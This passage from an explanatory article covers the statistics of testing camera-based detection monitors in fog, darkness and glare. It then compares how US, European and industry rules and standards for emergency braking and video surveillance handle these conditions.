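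Each condition needs a maximum miss rate and a maximum number of false alarms per day. The assessor should set both limits before the test and measure misses and false alarms at the same operating threshold. Otherwise a supplier could pass the miss test with a low threshold and the false-alarm test with a high one. The limits can differ between conditions. For example, an owner who sends extra patrols in fog might accept a 5% miss rate in fog but only 1% in other conditions.

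The assessor also has to define an event. For this fence, an event could be one person's approach, counted as detected only if the alarm sounds within five seconds of the person reaching the fence.

### Why 299 events?

A monitor with exactly 99% recall has a 0.99ⁿ chance of detecting n independent events in a row, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. A monitor with lower recall has an even smaller chance. So if a monitor detects all 299 events, either its recall is at least 99% or the test produced a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

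A test can also allow some misses, but it then needs more events:

| Recall to show | No misses | At most 1 miss | At most 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 7,750 |

The smallest test is the cheapest, but many good monitors would fail it. A monitor with a true recall of 99.5% would pass the 299-event test only 22% of the time, and one with 99.9% would pass 74% of the time. With the 773-event test, those pass rates rise to about 46% and 99%.

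This matters more when a monitor has to pass in ten conditions. With 299 events in each, or 2,990 in all, a monitor with 99.9% recall everywhere would have only a 5% chance of passing every test. With 773 events in each, or 7,730 in all, its chance would rise to about 92%. An owner who can't test that many events can accept a lower limit in some conditions or shrink the operational design domain.

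A supplier must not be able to repeat a failed test until the monitor passes. A monitor with 99% recall passes the 299-event test about 5% of the time, so it would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. The assessor should report every attempt, and a retest after a repair should use new events.

Most real tests include some misses, and a confidence interval then gives the range of true recall rates consistent with the result. If a monitor misses 6 of 300 foggy events, its observed recall is 98%, with an exact 95% interval of about 95.7% to 99.3%. This result doesn't establish whether the monitor meets a 99% requirement.

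The same reasoning works for false alarms, but with time counted instead of events. If false alarms arrive independently at an average rate of one a day, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in three days. Showing that the rate in fog is below one a day therefore takes 72 hours of fog without a false alarm. A site with fog 5% of the time would need about two months to accumulate those hours. Showing that the rate is below one a month would take about five years there.

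### Why testers stage events

If 5% of events happen in fog, an assessor who takes events as they come has about an even chance of collecting 299 foggy ones in 6,000 events, and needs about 6,600 for a 95% chance. A busy pedestrian crossing could supply 6,000 events in a few days, although those days might not fall in a foggy season, while a depot with ten intruders a year would take 600 years.

Assessors therefore stage events, for example by paying people to walk up to the fence whenever the visibility meter drops below 200 m. They can also collect more foggy events than would occur by chance. Weather chambers provide fog on demand, but only over short distances.

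Staged intruders can be too similar. If two employees in the same reflective jackets make all 299 approaches, the result may not hold for a child or for someone in dark clothes crawling along the ground. Clothing can matter a lot: in the IIHS braking tests, two cars did not slow at all when the test pedestrian wore reflective strips. The test plan should vary clothing, height, direction and pace, and record them so the assessor can see whether the misses have something in common.

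### Weighting by how often and how much it matters

A test with many extra foggy events gives a fair recall for fog but a misleading overall average. If a monitor has 99% recall in clear air and 60% in fog, a test with equal numbers of each would give 79.5%. To estimate overall recall in use, the assessor has to weight each condition by its share of real events. With fog 5% of the time and events spread evenly, the result is

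0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97%

That looks respectable, but about two-thirds of all the misses would happen in fog.

Incidents may also be more likely in fog. Drivers see pedestrians later, and intruders may choose nights when guards can't see far. If incidents are five times as likely per hour in fog, fog's share of incidents rises from 5% to 0.25/(0.95 + 0.25), or 21%. Overall recall falls to 91%, so with the same camera and model, the monitor would miss about 91 of every 1,000 incidents instead of about 30.

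The weights are only as accurate as the records used to estimate them. A road authority can use crash reports and weather data, but a depot with a few intrusions a decade has almost no such data. An intruder who learned that the monitor fails in fog would also make the weights wrong by waiting for fog.

An overall limit can also encourage a supplier to make the wrong improvement. In the first calculation, raising clear-air recall from 99% to 100% adds 0.95 points to the overall figure. To gain as much in fog, the supplier would have to raise recall from 60% to 79%. The clear-air change is easier, but it doesn't make the monitor any better in fog. A separate minimum for each condition avoids this problem and doesn't require guessing the weights.

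### Why one foggy night isn't enough

The figure of 299 assumes that the events are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the next. Successive video frames aren't independent. A person who takes 30 seconds to reach the fence appears in 30 frames from a camera that records one frame a second. If the monitor misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, because the fog, clothes and background are almost the same. Ten such approaches give 300 frames but only ten events.

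Even separate approaches on one night share the same fog, lamps and amount of water on the lens. A monitor might detect everybody on nine foggy nights out of ten and nobody on the tenth, when condensation forms inside its housing. Its true recall in fog would be 90%, but if the assessor staged all 299 approaches on a single foggy night, it would have a 90% chance of a perfect score.

To find such a fault, the assessor needs to test on more nights rather than add more approaches each night. The chance of missing every bad night falls below 5% after 29 foggy nights. At a site with 20 foggy nights a year, that would take nearly a year and a half.

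Real nights usually differ less than that. Survey statisticians use a formula for grouped data that also works here:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of events, m is the number per night, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same night. With ρ at 0.2, 300 approaches are worth very different amounts depending on how the assessor spreads them:

| Nights | Approaches per night | Effective number of events |
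|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 14 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 |
| 30 | 10 | 107 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

The assessor has to estimate ρ from how much the miss rate varies between nights, which is impossible with one night's data. The formula also describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how far to trust a test without misses. A practical rule is to report the number of nights, sites and cameras next to the number of events. If all three are small, a large number of events adds little information.

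### After approval

A certificate applies to one camera, one version of the software and one operating threshold. An update can improve detection in clear weather and make it worse in fog. After each update, the supplier can rerun the monitor on stored video of earlier foggy events, which takes hours instead of the seasons needed to record new ones. But if the developers also tune the software on those recordings, the test gradually becomes part of the training data, so the assessor should keep some recordings private.

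A comparison between versions is useful only if everyone knows what it measures. In a July information request to Tesla, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the company's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. The agency asked Tesla how it defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and what tests of poor visibility it ran before and after it dropped radar.

If a site stages one approach a week, a monitor whose recall has fallen to 90% will almost certainly miss at least one approach in a year. If recall has fallen only from 99% to 97%, the monitor still has about a 20% chance of going a year without a miss. Detecting small losses therefore requires pooling results from many sites that use the same system.

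The owner should also keep recording the weather, because the assessor's assumptions about it may be wrong. If there is fog 12% of the time instead of the assumed 5%, the monitor with 99% recall in clear air and 60% in fog has an overall recall of 94%, not 97%.

### The US emergency-braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets an unusually strict pass mark, requiring a car to warn the driver and brake by itself without touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead. The standard, published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to cars and light trucks built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

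The dark tests use a track lit to no more than 0.2 lux, with low beams and high beams tested separately. They include an adult dummy crossing from the right, one standing still and one walking along the road. The car may approach at any speed from 10 km/h up to 60, 55 or 65 km/h, depending on the situation. AAA ran its night test at 40 km/h, and the 2025 cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs. A car needs more than twice as much distance to brake from 60 km/h as from 40 km/h.

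The rule leaves out much of what makes the dark difficult. Both the tests with a vehicle ahead and those with a child dummy stepping out from behind parked cars take place only in daylight. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, so no test covers dusk or a lit street. IIHS found that one car slowed less for a dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10, so good results at both ends of the range don't guarantee a good result in between.

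Testers run the car only on dry roads with clean sensors, and never in rain or snow or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. Daylight tests also exclude driving towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's direction. The sun rises or sinks by at most 15° an hour, so on a road that runs towards it, this can exclude an hour or more after sunrise and before sunset.

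Two tests check for false braking in daylight, one with a steel plate on the road and the other with a gap between two parked cars. A system that braked for headlights reflected in a wet road could pass both.

The standard does require the car to detect a blocked sensor and show the driver a warning light. Fog between the car and a pedestrian doesn't block the sensor itself, so a system that failed to detect fog could arguably comply.

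The text specifies ranges of speeds but not the number of runs. If a laboratory ran each of the three dark situations once with each kind of beam, six runs without contact would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car avoids contact at least 61% of the time. But manufacturers certify their own cars and don't know which speeds the agency will choose, so they have good reason to test far more often. A strict limit can therefore lead to better evidence than the official test alone.

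Carmakers have objected to the rule since its adoption in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February. The group called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters story published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. It particularly objects to the requirement that cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph, which is tested in daylight.

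On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers to September 2032. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In the notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and therefore to sell them. The proposal would also add procedures for checking that a car detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

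*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, so two more years of delay would mean preventable deaths and injuries. The low-light tests found a weakness that a daytime test would have missed. Both sides can cite that result, either as a reason to give carmakers more time or as a reason to press them harder.

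### Euro NCAP's points for robustness

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, began scoring robustness in 2026. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026), about 80% of the points for frontal collisions come from the standard range of tests, which Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines as the most basic and controlled form of each test. Another 10% come from harder speeds and impact positions, and the last 10% from "robustness layers", which include changes in the target's movement, roadside clutter, darkness and weather.

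Euro NCAP relies on data the manufacturer collected on the road for rain, fog, dirty sensors and low sun. The manufacturer has to document its datasets and methods and show that the function remains available in these conditions, though some loss of performance is acceptable. This is a much weaker requirement than a limit on misses, because a system can remain available and still miss many pedestrians.

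The programme can ask for a track test of some other layers. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes these tests in detail, with parked cars, bins, bollards and lamp posts near the pedestrian's path. Headlamp glare is the only light or weather condition tested. In the glare tests, a pedestrian crosses at night under street lights while a stopped oncoming car, 1.5 to 2.5 m behind the pedestrian's path, shines its low beams.

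Palao and colleagues explain that the tests have to give the same result at different laboratories without becoming too expensive. Fog and sunlight are hard to repeat outdoors, and road data covers more kinds of weather than a track could. But the manufacturer chooses the data, and a car that scored no points on the robustness layers could still earn about 90% of the points for frontal collisions.

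The research behind the scheme supports testing small changes to the scene. Palao and colleagues found that some cars with high scores in the standard test braked much less well when testers added traffic cones or partly hid the pedestrian. Because such small changes can weaken braking even in good light, a high score in the standard test is weak evidence of how well a car will brake in fog. The programme plans to extend robustness scoring to low-speed collisions from 2029.

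### Standards that require an argument

Most other standards leave the pass mark to the developer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a car's sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation, such as when the sun dazzles a camera. Developers have to look for conditions that can trigger such hazards and gather evidence that the car meets the criteria for acceptable risk, including in situations they did not foresee. They set those criteria themselves, and the standard doesn't specify a minimum recall for fog.

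ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components of road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the model, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also requires a structured argument, called a safety case. It lists many hazards to consider but sets no pass marks for performance on the road.

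Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance for machine learning, an applicant defines the operational design domain, shows that the data covers it, and demonstrates that the model performs well enough on new data from the same domain. The required performance depends on the aircraft function, so the guidance contains no general figure for haze or darkness.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, they must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which for a camera should include fog and glare. The Act doesn't set a minimum for accuracy or robustness in any of these conditions. It also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-approval laws.

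A required argument can cover combinations that no track test includes, such as a wet lens and an unfamiliar sign at dusk, and developers can't pass by tuning a system to a few known situations, as they can with a fixed test. But its quality depends on the person who checks it. An assessor can use the arithmetic for 299 events to check a developer's claims. If a developer claims 99% recall in fog based on 40 events without a miss, the data supports only about 93%, and less if all 40 took place on one night.

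Fixed cameras have been tested more directly. To test video detection systems, the UK Home Office created i-LIDS, a library of surveillance video with the true alarm events marked. One scenario shows an off-limits strip of ground beside a fence, filmed by day and night and in different weather. Suppliers could train on part of the library, while official evaluations used footage they had not seen. These evaluations tested the whole system, from video to alarm. However, the main score combines recall and precision over all the footage, so a high score doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance in fog.

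| Rule or standard | Pass mark | Darkness | Fog, rain and low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standard 127 | No contact | Track tests with pedestrians | Excluded from tests |
| Euro NCAP | Points towards a rating | Track tests | Manufacturer's own data |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer sets it | Developer's argument | Developer's argument |
| UL 4600 | None for performance | Safety case | Safety case |
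| EASA guidance | Depends on the function | Evidence for the stated domain | Evidence for the stated domain |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy | Not specified | Not specified |
| i-LIDS | One score for all footage | Recorded video | Some weather in recorded video |

None of these sets a separate maximum miss rate for fog, rain, a dirty lens or low sun. Only the US rule sets a firm limit for darkness, and that limit applies only to pedestrians.

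### Reporting results by condition

A regulator can ask for results without first setting a limit, as NHTSA did in its July 2026 request to Tesla, part of its investigation of crashes in poor visibility. For each version of the system since 2020, NHTSA wants the greatest distance at which the car can detect an object, the greatest at which it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla has to give these figures separately for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where severity varies, it also has to state the visibility or density of the fog. If it doesn't have these figures, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from the clear-air baseline.

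Detection distances are more useful than an average accuracy because a safe speed can be calculated from them. If a car detects a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead in fog, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in time from about 80 km/h. If it detects the vehicle only 20 m ahead in glare, the limit is about 43 km/h. A carmaker could use such figures to program the car to slow down as visibility falls.

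But a maximum detection distance can mislead unless it comes with the recall at that distance. A car might detect 1% of vehicles at 150 m but 99% only at 60 m, and either distance could count as its maximum. It would be better to ask how far away the system detects 99% of pedestrians and vehicles, and on how many separate occasions and days the company tested this. The list of conditions also omits darkness and rain, which are mostly outside the investigation.

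Other questions in the request come closer to asking for a full test report. For two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings, missed warnings and cases where no warning was needed or given, along with the threshold used. It also asks how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, how long the system takes to recognise a problem and alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. Tesla must also report any increase in missed detections where it changed the software to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

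Tesla can ask the agency to treat its answers as confidential, so car buyers may never see these figures.
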